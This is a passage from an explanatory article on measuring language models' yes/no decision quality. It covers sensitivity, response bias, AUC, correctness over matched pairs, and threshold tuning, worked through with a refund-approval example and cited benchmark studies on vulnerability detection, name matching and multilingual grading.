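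Dong and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they trained the open model Qwen3-8B to say yes more readily. They tested it on QuestBench, where a model must judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. Training moved c by 1.99 toward yes and raised d′ by 0.72, but AUC fell slightly, by 0.012. The original model's line had a slope of 1.42, and a threshold shift of 1.99 along such a line would by itself raise d′ by about 0.69. Nearly all of the apparent improvement is therefore an effect of the formula. Evaluators who can obtain scores should report AUC next to d′, especially when comparing a model at two thresholds.

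### Rates of 0 and 1

If the refund model refused every request with a revoked approval, its false-alarm rate would be 0, z(F) would be minus infinity and d′ would be infinite. The usual way around this is the log-linear correction, which adds half a yes answer to the count and one case to the total:

corrected rate = (yes answers + ½) / (cases + 1).

Evaluators apply the correction to both rates, even when neither is extreme, so that all models are treated the same. It has little effect on 90 hits in 100 cases, where the rate changes from 0.90 to 0.896. But for a model that always gives the same answer, the correction alone determines the result. Voxtral, one of the audio models in FriendBench, labelled all 96 pairs as familiar, and its c was −2.32. That value depends on there being 48 pairs of each kind. With 480 of each, the same behaviour would give a c of −3.08. In both cases d′ is 0.

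The correction can also dominate the comparison when a model makes a few errors. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether two names belong to the same person, such as a stage name and a birth name. They used 601 pairs of names, each written in both the Latin alphabet and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. For each pair they added a negative case with the name of a different person, nearly always someone with the same occupation. The positive and negative cases are more loosely matched than true matched pairs, because a whole name changes. Each question came in three wordings and with two assignments of the answer letters, giving 3,606 positive and 3,606 negative trials in each condition.

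The study shows why both rates are necessary. With Marathi questions and both names in Devanagari, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 8.5% of the matching pairs and Gemma-2-2b recognised 91.8%. But Gemma also said yes to about 75% of the pairs that named different people, while Qwen did so for 0.2%. Qwen had the higher d′, at 1.49 against Gemma's 0.72. The value of c works out at about +2.1 for Qwen and about −1.0 for Gemma.

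The difficulty arose when Gopal and colleagues compared the two scripts for Qwen with English questions. The hit rate doubled from 28% in Devanagari to 56% in Latin script, and false alarms rose from 1 to 14. d′ barely changed, from 2.77 to 2.83 (95% interval for the difference, −0.45 to 0.74). But a single answer out of 3,606 can move d′ by several times the difference between the scripts. If Devanagari had produced no false alarms instead of one, its corrected d′ would have been about 3.06, and with two it would have been about 2.62.

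Gopal and colleagues also calculated AUC, which needs no correction, from the difference between the model's raw scores for yes and no. AUC was 0.023 higher in Latin script (interval 0.014 to 0.033). The model therefore separates the names slightly better in Latin script, but d′ was too unstable to show it. AUC is more stable here because it uses the order of all the scores, while d′ depends on how many negative cases cross the threshold, and almost none do.

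The largest contrast between scores and answers came from a smaller set of 374 pairs with names and questions in Malayalam, a language of southern India with its own script. Qwen recognised only 5.3% of the matching names and rejected essentially all the non-matching ones. Its scores still separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.925, though its answers alone might suggest that it can't read the script. In the Marathi test, adding one constant, chosen on separate cases, to every score raised the average of the two accuracies from 0.525 to 0.879, so most of the failure there came from a misplaced threshold. The model may still be judging partly by how similar the names look, since a simple program that compared only the spelling also did well on the original cases.

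### Why c from one benchmark means little on another

The formula for c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the average positive and negative cases, so the same threshold can give a different c when the evaluator chooses different cases. For example, suppose a model answers yes whenever the evidence is above zero, and the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 within each group of cases. In one benchmark, the negative cases are obvious and average −2, while the positive cases average +1. The hit rate is 84%, the false-alarm rate is 2%, and c is +0.5, a lean toward no. In a second benchmark, the negative cases average −1 and the positive cases average +2. The same model now has a hit rate of 98%, a false-alarm rate of 16%, and a c of −0.5, a lean toward yes.

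To compare thresholds across benchmarks, an evaluator would need to know how much evidence each case contains, on a scale that doesn't depend on the benchmark. Yes/no labels don't provide that measurement. Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT that uses a rule to calculate the evidence in each question. A typical question, all of which are about everyday physics, describes a room as very dry, gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice.

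Behind each question are two whole numbers. The state v is the distance from normal, which is −2 for a very dry room and +3 for a dangerously wet one. The effect e of the tool is +2 for the humidifier and −3 for an industrial dehumidifier. The evidence score is the distance from normal before the action minus the distance after it:

ΔU = |v| − |v + e|.

The right answer is yes if ΔU is above zero. Combining the two rooms with the two tools produces a "quad" of four questions:

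| | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | ΔU = +2, yes | ΔU = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | ΔU = −2, no | ΔU = +3, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the rooms need. Each column is a matched pair, and the state of the room is the status variable.

The full test has 1,880 questions, 840 of them in complete quads, and half the answers in every situation are yes and half are no. Language models estimated the strength of each tool, and no human checked the individual questions. When a model from another family re-estimated the strength of 150 tools, its estimates matched the originals exactly for two thirds of them and were never more than one step off. Dong and colleagues simulated errors at this rate and found that the ranking of the models hardly changed. A program given only the words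 of the questions could not predict the answers better than chance.

### The slope and the crossing point

For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of yes answers at each level of evidence:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ))).

The slope a takes the role of d′, and a steeper curve means the answers change more sharply with the evidence. The crossing point τ, the evidence score at which the curve reaches 50%, takes the role of c. An unbiased model would cross near zero, and a positive τ means the model answers yes less often than the rule warrants. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had a slope of 0.65 and a crossing point of +1.29, so its curve gives a yes rate of 61% when the evidence score is +2 and 11% when it is −2.

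Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Within a family, sensitivity mostly rose with size, for instance from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter one. To check whether the slope measures anything beyond performance on their own questions about items such as humidifiers and ice packs, they compared it with d′ on four other benchmarks, using the 18 models with reliable values for both measures. The correlation was 0.67 on When2Call, 0.69 on QuestBench and 0.70 on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls a software function only when one fits the request. It was 0.02 on When2Tool, where models judge whether a task needs a tool.

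The slope's agreement with three of the four benchmarks is fairly good evidence that it captures a general ability to recognise when to act. Some of that agreement may reflect general competence, though. The correlations remained at 0.62 to 0.64 after correcting for model size, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 after correcting for scores on a broad knowledge test, which were available for only 15 models.

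The thresholds were less consistent. Of the 21 models whose crossing point was well determined, 18 leaned toward no, though reversing the wording of the question showed that in some of them this is partly a preference for the word "No". Size did not determine the lean, since two releases of Mistral-Small with 24 billion parameters each had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Across the 18 models, the crossing point had almost no relation to c on When2Call or QuestBench, and its correlation of 0.51 on BFCL depended on three models. This could be because c reflects each benchmark's mix of cases or because the lean itself varies with the kind of decision, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the shop can't learn from a test about humidifiers whether a model will approve too many refunds.

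The crossing point itself needs a cautious reading, because the S-shaped curve is only a rough description of the answers. These are the median yes rates of the 21 models:

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median yes rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The yes rates jump between −1 and 0 and are nearly flat elsewhere, so the models respond to whether an action helps or harms but hardly at all to how much. For 9 of the 21 models, the yes rate stays below 50% at every level of evidence, so the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% does not correspond to anything in their answers. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of the crossing point and the models' ranking by it.

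The jump also comes one step too early. Every question with a score of 0 involves a tool that slightly overshoots, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. The rule counts these as no because the person ends up as far from normal as before. Models accepted them about as often as helpful actions. These answers may be wrong, or they may reflect the fact that people get out of an ice bath once they have cooled down. Testing the questions on people might have settled this, but nobody did so.

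The crossing point also depends on sensitivity. Dong and colleagues found that it is very close to −0.09 + 3.22 × (c/d′), with c and d′ calculated from the same questions. A model with a c of 0.5 would have a crossing point of about 3.1 if its d′ were 0.5, but about 1.0 if its d′ were 1.5. Larger models in a family tend to cross nearer to zero, and part of this trend reflects better discrimination rather than a weaker lean.

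Even for one model on one benchmark, c can depend on which answers are available. TypeSafe's Jev had a c of −1.15 on When2Call, a strong lean toward calling, when it only had to judge whether a tool call was right. When Dong and colleagues let it choose between calling the tool, asking the user for missing details and declining, it asked in most cases where details were missing, and c moved to +0.02. If the shop allows its model to refer doubtful requests to a manager, it will have to remeasure the model's lean toward paying.

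## What does counting pairs with both answers right add?

The refund model's hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 60% don't determine its pair correctness. To find that, the evaluator has to check the two answers to each request together and count the pairs in which both are right.

### Four outcomes for each pair

Two yes/no answers can combine in four ways. R is the share of pairs with both answers right, Y is the share with yes to both, and N is the share with no to both. X is the share of reversed pairs, in which the model refuses with a valid approval and pays without one. The four shares add up to 1:

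| | Approval revoked: model refuses | Approval revoked: model pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in force: model pays | R | Y | H |
| Approval in force: model refuses | N | X | 1 − H |
| Total | 1 − F | F | 1 |

The totals at the edges of the table give

H = R + Y and F = Y + X.

Subtracting one from the other gives

H − F = R − X.

Y drops out because a pair with two yeses adds equally to both rates. Adding H and F and then subtracting 1, in the form R + Y + N + X, gives

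H + F − 1 = Y − N.

Here R and X drop out, because each of those pairs contains one yes and one no.

The two simple measures from signal detection are therefore differences between shares of pairs. H − F equals R − X, the share of pairs in which the approval changes the answer in the right direction minus the share in which it changes the answer in the wrong direction. H + F − 1 equals Y − N, the share of double yeses minus the share of double noes. For the refund model, R − X is 0.30 and Y − N is 0.50, but neither difference shows how large its two parts are. Accuracy doesn't show this either, because it equals (1 + R − X)/2 and so depends only on the first difference.

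Because the four shares add up to 1, three of them can vary freely, and H and F supply only two equations. The evaluator needs a third number, and pair correctness, R, can fill the gap. Once R is known, the others follow:

Y = H − R, X = R − (H − F), N = 1 − F − R.

### How much the two rates leave open

No share can be negative, which limits R from both sides. Y and N are at least zero only if R is no larger than H and no larger than 1 − F. X is at least zero only if R is no smaller than H − F. Together these conditions give

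max(0, H − F) ≤ R ≤ min(H, 1 − F).

For the refund model, R can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40. These are the two extremes per 100 pairs, with the value for independent answers between them:

| | Both right (R) | Yes to both (Y) | No to both (N) | Reversed (X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest correct pairs | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Independent answers | 36 | 54 | 4 | 6 |
| Most correct pairs | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

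Every row has 90 hits, 60 false alarms and an accuracy of 65%. In daily use, if half of the requests had a valid approval, all three models would make the same number of wrong payments on average, and the same number of wrong refusals. The rows differ in how the approval line affects the decision.

With 30 correct pairs, the approval never changes the decision in the wrong direction. The model pays 30 requests only when they have a valid approval, pays 60 with or without one, and refuses 10 either way. If a valid approval raises the score of every request, a single threshold cannot produce a reversed pair. So if pair direction is 100%, R is exactly H − F. The evaluator would next look for what the 60 requests have in common, such as small amounts or polite letters.

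With 40 correct pairs, the model scores higher on R, but that doesn't make it the better model. It also gets 10 pairs backwards, paying those customers only when the manager has revoked the approval. Such pairs are strange enough to read one by one. The model may have misread an unusual phrase, such as "revocation withdrawn", or the evaluator may have swapped the right answers.

Independent answers would mean that knowing the model's decision on one version of a request doesn't help to predict its decision on the other. The expected share of correct pairs is then H × (1 − F) = 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. To see what moves R away from this value, write each yes as 1 and each no as 0. Y is the average product of the two answers in a pair, which equals H × F plus their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Since R = H − Y,

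R = H(1 − F) − covariance.

The case offset normally makes the covariance positive, because a persuasive letter makes a yes more likely with either approval status. Real models should therefore tend to get fewer pairs right than they would if their two answers were independent.

The two bounds differ by the smallest of the four rates in the original table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. For the refund model, that is the 10% of misses. The range for R is therefore narrow if a model almost never misses or almost never gives a false alarm. It is widest when H and F are both 0.5, where R can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If R is 0, the model never changes its answer with the approval. If R is 0.5, it changes its answer in every pair, but in the right direction only half the time.

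### Similar pair correctness, different failures

Researchers who test whether models can find security flaws in software already count all four outcomes. Each of their pairs consists of a flawed function and its fixed version, and the yes answer is "vulnerable". *Let the Trial Begin* (2025), which describes a mock court where language models debate a piece of code, defines the outcomes as pair-wise correct, vulnerable, benign and reversed. They correspond to R, Y, N and X.

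Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, compared 68 models on 1,000 pairs of functions written in C or C++. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted. Four of the models show how much R leaves out:

| Model | R (%) | Y (%) | N (%) | X (%) | R − X (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 |
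| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder get nearly the same share of pairs right, but a security team would find them very different to use. GPT-5.2 misses only 7% of the flawed functions but flags 84% of the fixed ones. Qwen3-Coder misses almost half of the flawed functions and flags 44% of the fixed ones.

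F1, a popular summary score, also hides this difference. It combines the hit rate with the share of flagged functions that are flawed. When there are as many flawed as fixed functions, it equals 2H/(1 + H + F). GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven commercially hosted models on these pairs, at 0.672, but a program that flagged every function would score 0.667. Choosing a model by F1 would mostly favor models that flag many functions. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with Y and only 0.16 with R.

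Qwen3-8B, a small model, has a higher R than Claude Opus 4.8, but it has about six times as many reversed pairs. When Opus gives the two functions different verdicts, it is right nine times out of ten, while Qwen3-8B is right less than two thirds of the time. Anything that makes a model's answers vary within pairs, including chance, can produce both correct and reversed pairs. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) notes that reversed pairs typically become more common as pair correctness improves.

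Cichoń and Dmitruk correct for this by subtracting X from R to get what they call the "net score". It correctly ranks Opus well above Qwen3-8B. But R − X equals H − F, so an evaluator could calculate the net score from unpaired answers. Reporting both R and X keeps the information that the subtraction removes, and Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend publishing all four shares.

The results also fit the prediction about case offsets. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than they would have if their answers were independent. For Opus, H is 71.0% and F is 55.2%, so R must lie between 15.8% and 44.8%, and would be 31.8% if the answers were independent. The measured R is 17.7%, close to the minimum. Opus seems to judge most functions by the code that the fix left unchanged.

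### Pairs with the same right answer

The limits on pair correctness take the same form when a pair consists of a question and a reworded version with the same right answer. Jiang and Zhai (2026) proved in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that if a model's accuracy is A₀ on the original versions and A₁ on the reworded ones, the share of pairs with both answers right can take any value from max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) to min(A₀, A₁). In the refund test, accuracy is H on the positive members and 1 − F on the negative members, and substituting these for A₀ and A₁ gives the earlier bounds on R.

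Their test problems describe a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask whether one person is in front of another. The reworded version turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles their order. The lines come in nine lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs for each length.

GPT-5-mini was right in 70.0% of the original problems and 72.0% of the reworded ones, but it got both versions right in only 54.6% of pairs. It got both wrong in 12.6% and exactly one right in 32.9%. Only the original was answered correctly in 278 pairs and only the reworded version in 314, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the averages. The two accuracies alone would have allowed any share of pairs with both answers right from 42% to 70%.

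Pairs that share a right answer test stability, that is, whether the decision survives a change that shouldn't matter. Pairs with opposite right answers test whether the decision responds to the status variable. The same behaviour can therefore be good in one test and bad in the other:

| Model's answers | Same right answer | Opposite right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both versions | Both right or both wrong | One right, one wrong (Y or N) |
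| Different for the two versions | One right, one wrong | Both right or both wrong (R or X) |

A model that always says yes is perfectly stable. If yes is the right answer to half of the line problems, it gets both versions right in half of those pairs but in none of the refund pairs. A model that changed its answer after every small edit would never give the same answer twice in a refund pair, so it might seem very responsive to the approval, but it would get one version wrong in every pair of line problems. Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as almost the opposite of adversarial examples, which alter the input so that a model's answer changes but the right answer doesn't. The shop could run both tests by adding a third version of each request, with the approval still in force and the customer's letter reworded.

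Counting how often the answer changes is not enough in either test. When Jiang and Zhai disabled selected components of the model Qwen3-8B, the share of line problems on which it gave both versions the same answer rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original problems and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the reworded ones. The evaluator needs to know the right answers to distinguish agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. The same applies to refund pairs, where a changed answer can mean either R or X.

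### When a score leaves out the pairs with equal answers

Some evaluations report how often a model is right among the pairs in which its two answers differ. This share, R/(R + X), can be high even when the model gets few pairs right. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to recognise false mathematical claims. They tested it on 200 pairs, each with a true statement from a research paper and a version they had made false. The model gave different verdicts to the two statements in 41% of the pairs, and it was right about both in 84.1% of those. Multiplying the two figures gives 34.5%, the share of all pairs in which it judged both statements correctly.

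The published rates are enough to reconstruct the counts for the four outcomes. With "true" as the yes answer, Euston judged both statements correctly in 69 pairs, called both true in 28, called both false in 89 and judged both wrongly in 13. One pair lacks a usable verdict. Euston most often rejected the true statement along with the false one. The 84.1% leaves out these 89 pairs entirely, and they also explain why Euston rejected 51.5% of the true statements.

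Cheng and colleagues warn that it is easy to claim too much from the 84.1%. But they also describe the model as abstaining on the other pairs, which is misleading. In a pair with equal verdicts, Euston gave two definite verdicts, one of which was wrong. The description makes more sense for the use they intend, where someone has both statements and wants to know which one is false. That person could treat equal verdicts as "don't know" and trust the different ones, which a reader with a single statement can't do.

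Before training, the model Euston started from gave different verdicts in 21% of pairs and was right in 40.5% of those, so it got both statements right in only 8.5% of pairs. This was partly because it often failed to finish, giving no usable verdict on 38% of the statements. Training raised the share of pairs with both statements right to 34.5%. That large improvement describes the result better than the 84.1% does.

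Cheng and colleagues also report a score for all 200 pairs that gives half a point for equal verdicts. Euston gets 64.0%. This looks like a measure of pair correctness, but

R + (Y + N)/2 = (1 + R − X)/2,

which is ordinary accuracy. Euston's accuracy on the 400 separate statements was 63.75%, and the missing verdict accounts for the difference. Giving half credit for equal answers therefore cancels everything that the pairing had added.

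### What a failed pair leaves unexplained

A low R shows that many pairs failed, but not how they failed or which correction is needed. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) looked for security flaws in two steps. One agent, a language model with tools for searching the code, listed suspicious statements, and a second agent examined each of them. A function counted as vulnerable if the second agent confirmed at least one statement. Out of 200 pairs, the system got 47 right with Qwen 3.8 and 59 with DeepSeek V4.1. With Qwen it cleared both functions in 107 pairs and flagged both in 36, while with DeepSeek it cleared both in 20 and flagged both in 108. A developer would want to lower Qwen's threshold for confirming a flaw and raise DeepSeek's.

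Even the four shares don't identify the cause of an error. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting got 84 pairs right and flagged both functions in 103. In those 103 pairs, it might have flagged the fixed function for the original flaw or for something else in the code. Pinzger and colleagues counted the pairs again under a more lenient rule. This rule required an acceptable explanation for the flawed function but treated a flag on the fixed function as an error only if the explanation pointed to the flaw that the programmer had removed. The number of correct pairs rose from 84 to 151, so in at least 67 of the 103 pairs, Opus flagged the fixed function for something other than the original flaw.

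Some of these other complaints may be justified, because a function can have a second flaw that the fix didn't touch. The pair is then faulty, because "vulnerable" is the right answer to both versions. Other complaints are probably imaginary. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* reports that models tend to over-analyse the checks that a fix has added and to find problems where there are none. The lenient count doesn't distinguish justified complaints from imaginary ones, so it overestimates how often the model's verdicts are right. The refund test can have faulty pairs too. If a letter lacks a receipt that the shop's rules require, the right answer to both versions is no, even for the one with a valid approval.

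A model can reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons, so correct pairs also need checking. Pinzger and colleagues used a language model to compare the explanations with flaws that two people had verified by hand, and also required the system to have found the right place in the code. DeepSeek V4.1 had more correct pairs than Claude Sonnet 5.5 (59 against 52), but fewer of them passed this check (42 against 44). *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of model responses contained correct reasoning about both the flawed and the fixed version. Decision models give no explanations, so an evaluator can't apply this check to them.

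## How much can a better threshold repair?

Moving the threshold is the easiest way to change a model's decisions because it requires no retraining or new prompt. A higher threshold can correct most of the errors caused by a bias toward yes if that bias is about the same in every case. If the bias varies widely, even the best threshold leaves most of these errors uncorrected.

### Finding the best threshold

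The shop should pay a request whenever paying has the lower expected cost. Landy derives the rule from Bayes' theorem. Before anyone reads a request, the odds that its approval is valid depend only on how common valid approvals are. The evidence in the request then raises or lowers those odds. The shop should pay if the resulting odds exceed the cost of a wrong payment divided by the cost of a wrong refusal. In the equal-variance model, evidence at a distance x above the midpoint of the two curves multiplies the odds by exp(d′x), and solving for x gives the best criterion:

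c* = (1/d′) × [ln(share revoked / share valid) + ln(cost of wrong payment / cost of wrong refusal)].

If both errors cost the same, the second logarithm is zero, and what remains is the formula from the comparison of friends and strangers.

Suppose 90% of approvals are valid and a wrong payment costs the shop 20 times as much as a wrong refusal. The first logarithm is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 and the second is ln 20 = 3.00. Dividing their sum, 0.80, by the refund model's d′ of 1.03 gives a best c of about +0.78. The model should therefore lean toward refusing, but its actual c is −0.77, a bias of about the same size toward paying.

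The table shows what 1,000 requests would cost, with a wrong refusal counting as 1 and a wrong payment as 20:

| Threshold | Wrong payments | Wrong refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (c = −0.77) | 60 | 90 | 1,290 |
| No lean (c = 0) | 30 | 273 | 880 |
| Best (c = +0.78) | 10 | 543 | 740 |
| Refuse every request | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The best threshold cuts the cost by 43%. But the shop would then turn away 543 of the 900 customers with a valid approval, and its cost would be only 18% lower than if it refused everybody. Most of the remaining cost comes from the model's weak sensitivity. With a d′ of 2, the best threshold would bring the total cost down to about 410.

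### When a lean is right

Whether a c of −0.77 is a fault depends on base rates and costs. If 90% of approvals are valid, it would be the best value for this model when a wrong payment costs about four times as much as a wrong refusal. If the two errors cost the same, the best c would be −2.14, so at −0.77 the model would be too reluctant to pay. Base rates and costs can also favour opposite thresholds. Landy's baggage screener rarely sees a weapon, which favours a high threshold, but missing a weapon can be disastrous, which favours a low threshold. He notes that people are bad at setting the threshold when one of the answers is rarely right.

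Matched pairs can't show how common each status is in use, because the evaluator writes one valid and one revoked version of every request. Using the test set's 50% in the formula would give a best c of +2.91, and at that threshold the shop would pay fewer than 1% of the valid requests. The share of valid approvals has to come from the shop's own records.

The shop could also put that share in the prompt and leave the adjustment to the model. An ideal judge who learned that 90% of approvals are valid, rather than 50%, would raise its log-odds by ln 9, or 2.20, for every request. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave stated base rates to six open models asked to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Before assistant training, the models moved their log-odds by less than the stated odds called for, and after it, most moved them by more. Stating a base rate in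 the prompt therefore moves the threshold, but the shop would have to measure how far.

If the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that requests scored 0.8 are valid 80% of the time, the shop can use a simpler rule and pay when the odds that a request is valid exceed 20 to 1, a threshold of 20/21, or about 0.95. This works only if the scores are calibrated for the shop's actual requests. If they are calibrated on balanced pairs, the shop has to add 2.20 to the log-odds first or, equivalently, lower the threshold to 0.69. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right for calibrated scores only when both errors cost the same.

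The formula for c* also assumes that the evidence varies equally among positive and negative cases, and this often isn't true. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on telling true from false in 168,000 trials and found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 where the equal-variance model predicts 1. An evaluator with scores can avoid the assumption by calculating

0.9 × (1 − H) + 0.1 × 20 × F

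from the measured hit and false-alarm rates at every threshold, and choosing the threshold with the lowest result. This is the average cost per request, 1.29 for the refund model as it stands.

### Scores in the wrong order

No threshold can help if the scores run in the wrong direction. In a pilot, Laubrock asked four commercial models which German chat messages an AI had written. All four leaned strongly towards answering "human", and none recognised more than 16% of the AI messages with any of five prompts. Their confidence ratings showed that they needed different repairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold for answering "AI" could have recovered many of the missed messages. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was between 0.20 and 0.34. This model tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI messages,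 so any threshold that labelled more of the AI messages as AI would have mislabelled even more of the human ones.

The refund model doesn't have this problem, since valid approvals raise its scores on average. It may have a less obvious one.

### One threshold for very different requests

A persuasive letter can raise the score of a request whatever its approval status. To see what this does to the threshold, suppose the log-odds of paying consist of two parts:

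x = u + s/2 with a valid approval, and x = u − s/2 with a revoked one.

Across requests, the case offset u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. We assume for now that the status effect s, the shift within each pair, is the same for every request. As before, a pair is correct only if its midpoint, now u, is within s/2 of the threshold.

Let the status effect be 1 and the standard deviation of the offsets 2. Pair direction is 100%, because a valid approval raises the score of every request. The best place for the threshold is the centre of the offsets, but only a narrow window of half a unit on either side counts, and few requests fall into it:

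R = 2Φ(s / 2ω) − 1 = 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 0.197.

So with the best threshold, the model gets 19.7% of pairs right. It answers yes to both versions in 40.1% of pairs and no to both in the same share. If the threshold were 2 units too low, the model would get 12.1% right, answer yes to both in 77.3% and answer no to both in 10.6%. Moving the threshold to the centre would remove this bias towards yes but add only 7.6 points to pair correctness, because a rise in double noes would offset most of the fall in double yeses.

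An evaluator who ignored the pairing and calculated d′ from the pooled scores would get only s/ω = 0.5, even though the model reacts to the approval line in every request.

With less varied requests, the same status effect and the same misplaced threshold lead to very different results:

| Standard deviation of the offsets | Pooled d′ | Pairs right, threshold 2 units off | Pairs right, best threshold |
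|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 12.1% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8.8% | 9.9% |

In the first row, the model seems to perform very poorly until the threshold is moved. Similarly, a misplaced threshold caused most of the failure in Gopal and colleagues' test with Marathi names. In the last row, the threshold hardly matters. To get 90% of pairs right with a single threshold, the status effect would have to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the offsets.

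The threshold that gets the most pairs right may also be the wrong one for the shop. With offsets of standard deviation 2 and the same costs and base rates as before, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is 3.2 units above the centre. At that threshold, the model gets only 5.7% of pairs right and refuses more than 90% of valid requests. Such a shop needs a model with higher sensitivity, and choosing the threshold that maximises pair correctness would only raise its costs.

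### What random variation changes

Real models don't react to the approval by the same amount every time. The word "revoked" may count for more in a short letter than in a long one, for example. Suppose each of the two scores also contains an independent random part with standard deviation σ. With a status effect of 1, offsets of standard deviation 2 and the threshold at the centre, the results are:

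| σ | Pair direction | Both right (R) | Reversed (X) | Pooled d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 19.7% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 19.7% | 0.5% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 64% | 24.5% | 10.5% | 0.35 |

A little random variation lowers pair direction and leaves pair correctness almost unchanged. A large amount raises pair correctness, even though the model is worse at following the approval. The extra correct pairs occur by chance, along with many reversed pairs, so R − X falls from 19.7 to 14.0 points. An evaluator who compares two models by pair correctness alone could therefore prefer the more erratic one.

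### Refitting the threshold in DecisionPivot

Zhuang and colleagues tested how much a better threshold would help on the 2,400 yes/no pairs of their benchmark DecisionPivot. For each model, they chose the one threshold that gave the most correct pairs:

| Model | Pairs right at 0.5 (%) | Pairs right at the best threshold (%) | Pair direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux AutoThink | 87.2 | 87.8 | 97.5 |
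| StartLux Instant | 81.2 | 82.3 | 96.2 |
| Perplexity Decider | 74.1 | 74.2 | 92.3 |
| JEV-27B | 48.0 | 48.3 | 82.9 |
| Kev 27B | 45.6 | 47.5 | 84.0 |
| Clef 27B | 25.0 | 30.6 | 78.6 |

Clef 27B gained the most from the new threshold, probably because it was the most biased to begin with. Across the 12 task families that Zhuang and colleagues annotated, it was right in 76.7% of the cases with a planted problem but only 32.7% of those without one. Perplexity Decider was right in 80.9% of the cases of each kind, and it gained a tenth of a point from the new threshold. Even for Clef, the new threshold closed only about a tenth of the gap between pair correctness and pair direction.

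These gains are upper limits, because Zhuang and colleagues chose each threshold on the same pairs they used to measure the result. Choosing a single number on 2,400 pairs probably inflates the gains only slightly, and inflation can't explain why the gains are so small.

Large case offsets can explain it. In the model with random variation, Clef's two results (78.6% in the right direction and 30.6% right at the best threshold) correspond to offsets with a standard deviation of about 1.2 times the status effect. This is only an illustration, since a model with two adjustable quantities can match almost any two results. Part of the offset may also come from the task. A question about folder permissions and one about shipping fees could need different thresholds, but Zhuang and colleagues did not publish a test with a separate threshold for each family.

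### The same answer in 23 languages

Differences between groups of cases can be large even when the model orders the cases within each group almost perfectly. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, studied models that grade other models' answers. Their test sets pair a better and a worse answer to each question and, with professional translations, cover 23 languages. Four graders were language models that gave marks from 1 to 5, and the other four were reward models, which output a single number for an answer's quality.

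The usual test of such graders is pairwise accuracy, the share of questions for which the better answer gets the higher score. It corresponds to pair direction, although the two answers differ in more than one fact. Zhou and colleagues applied one threshold to all languages and measured how many answers passed. Even where pairwise accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 percentage points between languages. Since the content was the same, a 34-point gap means that at least 34% of the answers passed in one language and failed in the other, and one of those two decisions must be wrong.

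The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B had a pairwise accuracy on safety questions of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", it preferred the answer that challenged the premise in both languages. The answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

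Scores were generally higher in languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues found that models also tend to score texts higher when they are less certain about them, but this explains only part of the difference between languages. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, with acceptance gaps of 14 to 33 points. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap in current models is an open question.

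### Separate thresholds for groups

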